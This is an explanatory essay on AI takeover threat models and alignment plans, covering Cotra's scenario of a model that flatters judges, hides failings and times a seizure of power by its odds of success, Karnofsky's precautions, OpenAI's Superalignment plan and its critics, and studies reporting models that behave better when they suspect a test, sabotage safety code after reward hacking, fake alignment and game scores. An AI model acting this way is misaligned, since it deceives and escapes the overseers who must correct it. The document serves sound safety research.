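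An Alex that didn't care about reward might also rebel. Cotra compares Magma to people trying to control an advanced alien species by rewarding it, punishing it and deciding how it evolves. Whatever the aliens wanted, they would probably get more of it if they were free. She allows that Alex might truly want to help people. But a kind Alex would have had to play the training game as ruthlessly as any other, or training would have changed it, so Magma could not tell it from an unkind one by its scores in the laboratory. Cotra's case that kindness is unlikely depends instead on how many other motives could have led to the same behaviour.

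One commenter asked why Alex would try to take over humanity rather than only the datacentre or only Magma. In another exchange, Cotra explained that by "takeover" she meant whatever an AI would do to stop people from regaining control while it was still vulnerable to them. An AI that took over only its datacentre would still be in danger, because people could destroy the buildings it ran in. She was not at all sure that an AI would go on to kill everyone once it was secure. It might leave the Earth alone, because it would give up very little by doing so.

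### Where the first harm occurs

Alex does only limited damage in the laboratory. It tells white lies, flatters its judges and hides small failings, which Cotra compares to what students, employees and advertisers do all the time. It works with downloaded copies of parts of the internet, and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version. The deadly part of the story begins when copies of Alex start acting on the outside world.

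Alex could take over without anyone outside Magma using it. Magma might sell products that Alex has improved, but its customers would not need to interact with the model. Alex could count as internally deployed from its first day of work until the takeover under the definition that Stix and colleagues later used, which depends on who can use a system. Its copies still act outside the company, where they send emails, order synthetic DNA and move money. Even a rule requiring tests before Alex first connected to the internet would not stop it, because it would pass them.

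In a footnote, Cotra set aside cases in which Alex escapes during training, an outcome that would bring the harm forward. She thought such cases plausible and wrote that they made the true risk greater than in her story.

The scenario's sharp line between laboratory and world is also a simplification. Cotra wrote that the scenario was "not my mainline picture" of how transformative AI would arrive. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and no real line between "deploying today's model" and "training tomorrow's model". The best systems would have learned a great deal from years of work by their predecessors, which could include work for customers. Magma would also have been using weaker models to automate parts of its research for some time. She doubted that these differences made the situation much safer. She told the simpler story because it was easier to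 explain, and because she gave more than a 5% chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. If it came that soon, she thought it would be more likely to arrive in roughly this way.

A commenter found the deployment the least believable part of the story, because executives at large technology companies were already terrified of the lawsuits and bad publicity that an open-ended model might bring. That fear does restrain what a company offers to the public, but the agents METR found inside four companies in 2026 suggest that it is weaker for work the public doesn't see. Giving millions of copies money and letting them act freely on the internet is a much larger step, and a nervous company might well decide against it.

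### When an attempt pays

Alex might obey in the laboratory and rebel later without any change in its motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alex values obedience at 90, a successful seizure of power at 100 and a failed one at 0. An attempt with probability *p* of success is worth 100*p* on average, so it beats obedience only if *p* is above 90%. Alex therefore obeys in the laboratory, where *p* may be 1%, and after some months of work in the world, when *p* may be 50%. When *p* reaches 95%, Alex attacks. Magma could not infer from Alex's good behaviour at 1% and 50% what it would do at 95%.

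Magma can't remove Alex's incentive to take control, because it can't give Alex the maximum score of 100 every time it obeys. Training works by giving higher scores for better results, so it couldn't improve Alex if Alex always received the maximum. People would also sometimes score Alex too low by mistake. As long as they control the scores, Alex still has something to gain by taking control itself.

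Suppose Alex attacks too early and Magma stops it. Under the naive safety assumption, Magma gives the attempt a very low score, penalises any similar past incidents it finds, and trains Alex on invented situations like these. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a failed attempt is worth *F*, Alex does better on average by attacking when 100*p* + *F*(1 − *p*) is more than 90.

| Value of a failed attempt | Chance of success at which an attempt pays | Failures among attempts at exactly that chance |
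|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 90% | 1 in 10 |
| −100 | above 95% | 1 in 20 |
| −900 | above 99% | 1 in 100 |

Heavier punishment makes Alex wait longer before trying to seize power, which gives people more time. But it also means that fewer of Alex's attempts will fail, and a failed attempt is the clearest warning Magma could get. Cotra argues that punishment after the fact teaches Alex to avoid acts that people will be able to punish. A successful coup can't be punished, because afterwards nobody could lower Alex's score. The evidence from training fits the lesson Magma intended, never to seize power, and the lesson to seize it only when certain of success equally well.

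Another commenter thought that Alex would never attack early, because it would lose so little by waiting. The invented scores above support this if they are monthly and Alex looks ten months ahead. Attacking now with a 92% chance of success gives an expected score of 920. Obeying for one month and then attacking with a 99% chance gives 90 plus 99% of 900, or 981. But if Magma is about to replace Alex with a model that has different aims, waiting brings only 90. An AI that expects to be replaced soon has reason to attack even with a poor chance of success. A company that replaces its models often might therefore see more warnings than Cotra's story suggests, provided that the models do not count on their successors to act for them.

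These scenarios assume that Alex looks ahead. Peter McCluskey thought that by default Alex would care mainly about near-term results, because training for those is quicker. Cotra replied that Magma would naturally correct its scores as it learned how a piece of work had turned out, which would teach Alex to care about the corrected score. McCluskey accepted that this might make Alex care about outcomes months away, which he thought was somewhat close to what a major danger required. Shulman added that an AI that had taken power could also rewrite old scores, so Alex might join a rebellion for fear that the winners would otherwise lower its scores.

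### What Magma could do before it relies on Alex

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) dropped the assumption of a naive safety effort. In his scenario, Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, and has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. He used the term "nearcast" for working out what people should do if the key events happen soon, in a world much like the present one.

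Magma faces both "action risk" and "inaction risk". If it builds the system and uses it to make money or cure cancer, the system may turn against everyone. If it holds back, a less careful company may go ahead. Karnofsky considered using the system to be the dangerous act, whether or not Magma sells it. Unrestricted internet access might be enough for a misaligned system to find security flaws, copy itself widely and recruit human helpers.

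Karnofsky recommended using the most capable systems in limited ways at first. Suppose that Magma wants a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as any existing one. Its AI system, Alex, could send out unexplained code and step-by-step instructions for factory workers, and assure people that following them will work. Or it could explain enough for engineers to design the panel themselves. Karnofsky preferred the second approach, and suggested rewarding some systems only for plans that make sense to people and never for results. A system trained this way gains nothing by interfering with the world to improve its results. It could still gain by writing a persuasive but harmful plan, and it would probably be less useful than one free to act.

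Some of Karnofsky's tests address Cotra's fear that a model would wait patiently before misbehaving. Magma could take work it had already judged safe and check it with a hundred times the usual effort. It could also develop tools for reading a model's internal state and keep them out of training, because penalising a model whenever the tools show dishonesty may teach it to disguise its internal state as well.

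His most unusual proposal is to bribe a system into revealing that it wants power. Magma would put the system in a virtual world that it could either serve as intended or seize, and would promise to spend $10 million running that world and then shut everything down, whichever the system chose. Since seizing the virtual world brings no punishment, a system that wants power has a reason to do it now. In terms of the invented numbers, Magma offers certain success in a small world to make a bid for the real one, which might fail, less attractive. The test works only if the system believes the promise and does not prefer to behave well so that later systems like it can take the real world.

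Karnofsky put much of his hope in AI systems that check each other. A second model with abilities like Alex's may notice a deception that no person could. The humans then have to decide which of the two is lying, and the models might cooperate against them. Magma could make such collusion harder by giving the checkers different incentives, information and amounts of computing power. This would not stop all collusion, but even a slightly higher chance of being caught could make deception much less attractive.

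Karnofsky expected commercial motives to be insufficient here, because Magma would benefit from taking most of these precautions well beyond what a useful product would justify. An incautious company might train out each bad behaviour as it appeared and spend little on security, reasoning that its current systems could not destroy the world. One of those systems might then escape and leave backdoors for stronger ones to use later. This is the closest Karnofsky comes to saying that a company should be careful with a model long before the model could take over by itself.

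Karnofsky concluded that the risk was serious but not inevitable. He would be very pessimistic if AI systems quickly became far more capable than the people and systems supervising them, because every safeguard would then fail for the same reason. He would be optimistic if AI systems proved unlikely to play the training game at all, though he did not expect that.

### The costs of waiting and of acting

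In September, Karnofsky (2022) addressed the timing of Magma's decisions in *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis*. He defined the deployment problem as the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. He divided the future into phases, the first of which lasts until highly powerful and safe AI makes dramatic new abilities available to the world. Magma may therefore already have a transformative system during this phase and be holding it back.

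During this phase Magma should work on alignment, improve its security and make agreements with competitors, including mergers, so that each has less reason to hurry. It should also share information selectively, because an incautious group that obtained the weights of a powerful but misaligned model could deploy it. Sharing news of a security hole or a common cause of misalignment, however, might make even careless developers safer. Karnofsky added a fictional international agency, IAIA, to monitor dangerous projects and, if necessary, act against them.

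Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Magma's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Magma deploys it today, and that six months of further work would reduce this to 5%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a rival deploys first during those months, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, and that Magma could prevent this by deploying now. Waiting then carries a risk of 8.5%, made up of 4% from the rival and 4.5% from Magma, so Magma should wait. If the chance that the rival goes first is 20%, the risk of waiting rises to 12%, and Magma should deploy now. The decision therefore depends on Magma's guess about a rival's plans, and Magma stands to profit from deploying.

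Karnofsky thought that Magma might in some circumstances have to take a real risk of deploying catastrophically misaligned AI because others were about to do something worse. He wanted this to be a last resort with a high bar, since anyone in Magma's position might be biased towards thinking the world would be better off if they acted first. He also considered asking governments to suppress dangerous projects abroad through cyberattacks or threats of military force. One reader doubted that the pressure to race was as real as people assumed, since it was not clear that the leading companies knew what they would do with great power or why their rivals would do worse. If that reader was right, much of the inaction risk exists because companies believe in it.

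In Karnofsky's second phase, when Magma can be confident in its system, wide deployment becomes part of the defence against hostile AI. Safe AI throughout the economy could repair security flaws before hostile systems exploited them, and would compete with those systems for money and influence. Karnofsky therefore advises more than just keeping powerful systems in-house for longer. He recommends great care in the first use of a system, wherever that takes place, and broad release afterwards if the system has proved trustworthy.

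### Testing whether models behave better when they suspect a test

Karnofsky worried that a capable system would understand that its earlier punishments had come in tests, and would conclude once deployed that it could get away with more. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a related experiment, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 settings, that did not resemble the training.

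Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Under Cotra's naive safety assumption, Magma would have declared success after such a large improvement. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation was probably a test. Schoen and colleagues altered this reasoning to make the models more or less likely to treat the situation as a test. The models took fewer covert actions when they treated it as a test and more when they did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

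The result confirms an important part of Cotra's mechanism. These models knew enough about their situation to recognise an evaluation, and that knowledge changed their behaviour. This does not establish that they were hiding an ambition, just as driving more carefully with an examiner in the car does not show that a person has bad intentions. The rates also stayed low after the training, and altering the models' reasoning is artificial and may have effects of its own. A developer who sees a good score still has to work out whether the model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test, and staff would first find out during internal use.

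### Testing whether cheating leads to sabotage

Cotra's argument also depends on the assumption that small violations of what people want will lead to large ones. A commenter, Not Relevant, objected to the leap from pleasing judges to overthrowing them. Cotra granted that nobody would have rewarded Alex for seizing a datacentre, but she expected a capable model to apply what it had learned to new situations.

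In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested a version of this. One of them was Jonathan Uesato, who had helped Cotra outline her essay. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit with a signal of success before its tests could run. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. Such cheating is called reward hacking because the model gets the reward without doing the work. The model learned to cheat, as they intended.

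The model began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained at about the same time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to help code a safety project to detect reward hacking, it deliberately sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts, producing a weaker detector. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning in which it pretended to be aligned. Ordinary training with human feedback made it behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but it stayed misaligned on programming tasks where it acted more independently. Cotra had predicted something like this when she wrote that such fixes would make Alex safe in the situations people checked.

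The sabotage happened during the kind of work developers give their own models, with no customer involved. A model that weakened its developer's safety tools could make later deception harder to detect. The model in the experiment was not skilled enough to hide the sabotage, and the researchers had made cheating much easier to learn than it would normally be.

Another result fits Cotra's account less well. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, even though the rewards were the same. If seeking reward against people's wishes led to sabotage simply because it was rewarded, a sentence of permission should have made little difference. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the cheating counted as a betrayal, which supports TurnTrout's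 doubt that rewards alone determine what an AI comes to want. The result also partly supports Belrose and Pope, because a simple change to the training removed most of the problem. But the researchers had to know that the model was cheating before they could give it permission, and Cotra's Alex is careful to hide its cheating.

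## OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher and its critics

While Karnofsky was advising the fictional Magma to have AI systems check each other, OpenAI adopted a more ambitious plan to have AI do most of the alignment research. Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wanted to build one AI researcher that people could trust and have it work out how to align its more capable successors.

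### A minimal viable product

Leike first proposed this in March 2022 in a blog post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version worth releasing. Leike thought a complete solution to alignment might be beyond human ability, so he suggested a smaller target, an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger AI. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. People might ask it for a million ideas and keep the best. Leike also thought the field had more good projects than people to do them. With an AI researcher, a company could get more alignment research by buying more chips.

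In August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made the plan OpenAI's official approach in *Our approach to alignment research*. The first step was training on human feedback. People already preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a pre-trained model 100 times its size. But the method assumes that people can judge the work, and nobody can find every flaw in a large codebase. OpenAI therefore planned to train AI to help people judge. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws.

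OpenAI would then train a system with roughly human ability in the relevant fields to do the research. The system would propose and run experiments while people spent more and more of their time reviewing its work. If the work was good, OpenAI would run a great many copies to find better ways to align the next, more capable system. That system would take over the research and do the same for its own successor, so each system would only have to align one slightly more capable than itself.

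In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that AI should do 99% or 99.9% of the research tasks, which would multiply research output by 100 or 1,000. As with any partial automation, the tasks left to people would limit how fast the research could go, and under this plan most of those tasks would require judgement.

### Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, announced a team to carry out the plan. The name refers to aligning superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. They believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years, by mid-2027.

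OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", for use over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company bought more. If the total grew tenfold, the pledge would cover 2% of it. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless called it the largest commitment to safety research that any leading AI company or government had made. It added that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that AI companies should devote about half of their resources to safety.

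The plan had three parts: a training method, ways to validate the trained system, and stress tests of the whole process. The training method relied on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and another points out a bug, which is much easier for a person to confirm than to find. With the second model's help, people can train a system on harder tasks, and that system can help them judge tasks that are harder still. The team also wanted to understand generalisation, meaning how training on work people can judge affects a model's behaviour on work they can't.

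Leike proposed testing AI critics by planting flaws in answers. Researchers would add a subtle mistake to a copy of a good answer and see whether people could tell the two apart with and without AI help. They could also train the model to sort good answers from flawed ones, then compare how many flaws it recognised with how many it mentioned when asked for a critique. If it recognised 90% and mentioned 60%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A large gap would mean that the model was failing to report flaws it could detect. OpenAI had found a surprisingly small gap by 2022, but Leike was worried that it did not shrink as models grew.

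Validation was supposed to distinguish an AI that wanted to help from one that only pretended to. Like Karnofsky, Leike wanted to keep some of the checks out of training. The team would search automatically for situations in which the model behaved badly and look inside it for signs of a hidden plan. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 responded to. Most of the explanations were poor, but the method could cover every neuron in GPT-2.

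For the stress tests, the team would deliberately train deceptive models and check whether its methods caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into a building and shake the owner's hand. A test model might secretly try to get a person to say a catchphrase, which would show how good it was at deception without doing any damage. He did not want to train a model to escape because it might succeed.

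Leike gave AXRP a rough timetable. After two years, the team would need to know which techniques to use. After three, it would need to have mostly finished the automated researcher, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. OpenAI had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not clever enough to be very useful. If models were still too weak in four years, Leike expected the project to take longer but the problem to be less urgent.

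The team published its first paper in December 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). It addressed generalisation, using a small model in place of a human supervising a much cleverer AI. Collin Burns and his colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as able as GPT-2. GPT-4 did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, a far better model than the one that supplied the answers, when an adjustment let it depart from those answers if it was confident. This was encouraging, although a future model might learn to copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied the small model's.

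### An unproven researcher inside the company

Under this plan, OpenAI would have to use the automated researcher on some of its most sensitive work before it could be sure that the system was aligned. A footnote to the 2023 announcement lists assumptions that might fail as models improve, including that models cannot "detect and undermine supervision during training". If that assumption failed, the training meant to make the system trustworthy would stop working before any employee had used the finished system.

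A misaligned automated researcher might also do harm through its research. Leike told AXRP that a clever system could present results and techniques that would give it, or a related system, more power if OpenAI adopted them. The AI in Shlegeris's story has to break into its developer's servers, but this one would only have to write a paper that persuaded OpenAI to train its successor with a flawed method.

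In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike said that automated research needed especially close scrutiny. He also listed safeguards that this work allowed. The system could operate without internet access, lasting memory, long-term goals or the ability to run arbitrary code. OpenAI might also deliberately damage the model so that it knew less about subjects it didn't need. These measures would not contain a very clever system that was trying to escape, but they would add a margin of safety for a while.

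An automated researcher used in-house only has to be useful to its developer, which can accept a slower or more expensive system if it is easier to trust, whereas a chatbot that is safer but noticeably less capable may lose customers to a rival. Under the 2022 plan, OpenAI also intended to give outside alignment researchers access once it had a useful model, but its own researchers would still have had to use and check the system first.

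Leike worried about a case where nobody could settle whether a system was safe. In his hypothetical, the company thinks the system is probably aligned, a few experts disagree, and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. The experts ask for another week, find nothing conclusive, and ask for one more. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that delay could also set back safety if the system was meant to do alignment research. Leike agreed, and said the way to avoid such a dilemma was to get much better at measuring how aligned a system was. He also wanted independent auditors, because a company can easily convince itself of what it has an incentive to believe.

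### Whether one AI can vouch for another

In *Godzilla Strategies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) compared plans of this kind to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He wrote that no such scheme, however clever, would raise property prices in Tokyo. He took the joke from a comic essay about using unreliable software to correct hardware errors.

Wentworth's main objection was that people could not recover from a mistake. They would ask one AI to check another because they could not see the problems themselves, so they would not notice when the checker was wrong. They would have the same problem if an AI that was only somewhat aligned helped build a new one, because they would already have used any better way of detecting misalignment on the old system. He thought that discussing particular failures and fixing each one gave researchers false confidence, since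 something they had not thought of was bound to go wrong.

Many commenters replied that engineers routinely build reliable things from unreliable parts. One worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of products in which software detected and repaired hardware errors. Wentworth answered that error-correcting codes follow from a very well-understood theory of information, and that alignment had no comparable theory. Another commenter added that such engineering works because failures are mostly independent. If ten checks each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that a single shared flaw defeats all ten, the chance of missing the system is at least 5%, however many checks of the same kind are added.

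Another reply drew on politics and trade, where competition between politicians or companies benefits voters and customers even though they know less than the people they deal with. A developer could run two competing systems instead of two copies of one, without increasing the total amount of AI, and reward whichever was more helpful. Wentworth doubted that human approval would matter much to systems that could copy themselves and outthink people. His answer is convincing for AI that has already escaped human control, but an automated researcher would start out on its developer's chips, where people could still decide which system to keep.

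Another commenter disagreed with Wentworth about where the plan starts, comparing the first system to an ordinary Tokyo policeman who helps train a slightly more powerful policeman, and so on. If one of them can't see how to make the next one safe, he says so and the process stops. Wentworth replied that a hundred steps gave a hundred opportunities for something to go wrong. If each step has a 5% chance of an unnoticed failure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in ten steps is about 40%. The plan needs either much safer steps or some way to find and fix a failure.

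Wentworth's claim was narrower than the joke suggests. *Utilizing AI for alignment*, a summary of a conversation with him, points out that alignment researchers already use AI whenever they search Google. In the comments on his own post, Wentworth had explained that he mainly objected to plans in which one AI saving people from another was the primary means of alignment. He thought such a plan might work with very good tools for understanding a model's internals, but that most of the alignment would then come from the tools. His objection hardly applies to a researcher who uses AI to find papers, but it applies fully to a plan for AI to do 99.9% of the research.

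Leike answered that people should not trust the AI researcher. They should discard any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate, and the validation tests would give them evidence that did not depend on the system's own claims. He also expected each step to be small. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a post from November 2025, made a similar argument with newer evidence, saying that current models were clever and very aligned, so people could use them to monitor the next generation. This works if current models are as aligned as they appear, which Wentworth would question.

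In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that its existing methods would not scale. But he objected that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, so OpenAI would need to align a dangerous system before it could get any help. He could not see how this made the hard parts of the problem easier. Filan similarly asked Leike what would be left for OpenAI to solve if it could align a creative planner that understood misalignment.

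OpenAI had acknowledged in its 2022 plan that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous. Leike hoped to avoid this by dividing research into small tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment. An AI could do each task well without pursuing a long-term goal. His safest example was a program that proves mathematical theorems, since a simple checker can confirm every proof. Such a program would help with some alignment research, but it is very different from one that decides what the research should be. Leike thought we could learn only from experience whether models would become useful before they became dangerous.

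### Whether people can judge the research

Leike based much of his optimism on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. A football crowd can tell who is winning without being able to play, and most people can choose a good phone but could not build one. Someone given the solution to a hard math puzzle can often check it quickly, even if finding it would have taken years.

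Leike's example closest to alignment research was an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike considered very high for so little effort. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. The experiment suggests that reviewers can detect some differences in quality, but it doesn't show that they could catch a serious error in research on which human survival depended.

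Leike himself listed exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. Shoppers cannot judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, so companies sell many bad ones. A deceptive AI could make its work much harder to check. It might plant a weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that a program contains an attack also can't run it to see what happens. Rewriting the program might then be easier than finding the flaw.

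Yudkowsky had rejected relying on checks in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that an AGI would be valuable because it could consider possibilities that people could not, and that for the same reason people could not foresee all the consequences of what it produced. He did not believe that an AGI could produce anything powerful enough to save the world that people could also safely check before using. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research people find it far easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. In late 2022, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also encouraged readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan. A comment on *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* welcomed more critiques of "our approach".

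Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly discussing different things. People may be able to check a thousand modest findings from a human-level AI even if they may not be able to check a single invention from a vastly superhuman one. Leike's plan relies only on the modest findings at first. He added that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else.

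In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute accept that human research contains undetected errors but argue that automated research could make them harder to find. Their argument does not depend on the AI deliberately sabotaging the work. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what an experiment with a small model implies about a much larger one. People disagree about some fuzzy tasks and also make systematic mistakes on them.

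Training against human judgement removes only the errors people notice. If 100 of every 1,000 papers are badly wrong and reviewers catch 90 of them, about 1% of the papers that pass are wrong. If an AI learns to avoid the obvious mistakes but still gets 100 papers wrong, and reviewers catch only 50, more than 5% of those that pass are wrong. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

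A set of correct papers could still lead to a false conclusion. Ten papers might each give some reason to think the next model is safe, but all rely on the same assumption about how models behave. Anyone who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident. Copies of one AI share weights and training, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of separate human laboratories. Scientists usually correct such errors eventually, as physicists did when they abandoned the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. But a company that wrongly concluded a powerful model was safe might not have the chance to correct its mistake.

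Scalable oversight may not solve this problem. It breaks a hard question into easier ones, but some of these still need judgement, and someone has to combine the answers while allowing for errors they share. Filan raised a related worry with Leike, that people and their AI critic might learn together to prefer criticisms that merely sounded good. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out, and proposed to measure it by training a deceptive model and seeing whether the critics exposed the deception. That would be good evidence about the kinds of deception researchers knew how to produce, but Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with honest mistakes that neither the researchers nor the critics recognise.

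### Help for alignment and help for everything else

Leike admitted that most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning. They wrote code, trained models and looked at graphs. An AI that could do this work could also make AI more capable, so the rapid acceleration that Karnofsky and Davidson had described might start before alignment research had caught up.

Leike replied that companies would automate machine learning research whatever his team did, so alignment researchers might as well benefit. He argued that automation would also let a company move chips to alignment whenever its methods proved inadequate, which would be easier than persuading people to change jobs. He told AXRP that if automation helped alignment and capability research equally, the alignment community would gain more than the much larger group working on capability.

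This last argument depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capability. If AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to each group, alignment research grows elevenfold and capability research only doubles. But if AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, both grow tenfold and alignment research is still a tenth the size of capability research. To get the first result, a company would have to choose to give alignment a large share of its AI workers.

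*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that alignment and capability research overlap but argues that this makes matters worse, because unaligned systems are much easier to build than aligned ones. An advance that helps with both would therefore tend to produce unaligned systems first. According to the essay, a company could build a tool that was better at capability research and use it only for alignment, but this would take great discipline and good security. The essay predicts that product incentives will instead push companies towards using their research tools to speed up everything.

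One of Leike's early readers was more sympathetic, commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment* that alignment help from weak AI was a significant reason for optimism, but that delegation could fail in many ways. The reader therefore considered getting good research from early AI systems about as important as doing alignment research without them. People who have worked on a problem for years are also better at recognising bad answers to it.

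### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20% of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike joined Anthropic later in May.

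The team's end counts against Leike's hope that companies would move chips to alignment when they needed to. OpenAI had publicly promised a fixed amount of computing power, yet the team reportedly lost out to other uses within ten months. A company with an automated researcher would face the same choice every day, because the same AI could work on either alignment or products. Nobody had built an automated researcher, so the team's end does not show whether one could work.

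### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents could do some of the work Leike had described. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's false belief. Chen and Kirchner carried out the study at Anthropic with Wen, of the University of California, Berkeley.

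Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores and code. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use data from the tests.

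Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, using three to five tests for each behaviour. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on each of two tests would score 40%, while one that closed 80% on the first and none on the second would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

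The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. Models trained with their top-scoring methods did better than the untrained model on a further test that the agents did not know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When an automated auditor held longer conversations with the trained models, it found less of the bad behaviour in almost every case.

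Chen and colleagues also asked 28 technical AI safety researchers for ideas. All had worked in the field for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

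The comparison was very uneven. The agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods and then refine the methods the agents find.

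In another comparison, more relevant to Leike's plan, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents did not seem to need a person to tell them where to begin. But people had chosen the ten problems and the tests that defined success, which are among the hardest parts of alignment research to get right.

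The study tests the objection that any AI able to help with alignment must already be too dangerous to use. Under supervision, Claude Opus 4.8 did useful research on problems that some experienced people had failed to solve in one attempt. It sometimes cheated, and monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a test or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these methods were among the study's reported results, but the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

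Wentworth's objection remains untested, because the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the monitor that confirmed the cheating were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Such monitoring works against an agent that takes shortcuts to improve its score, but if the model had a hidden aim, the monitor might share it. Chen and colleagues also avoided the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because they deliberately chose failures that existing tests could measure. They warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, or to new failures that nobody has written a test for. They also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers can get feedback on capability more easily.

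They came closest to OpenAI's plan when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data, and the best raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so the score may be somewhat inflated, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, so a person could read them all before using them, which would be impossible with the output of the workforce Leike hoped would do thousands of years'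 worth of research every week.

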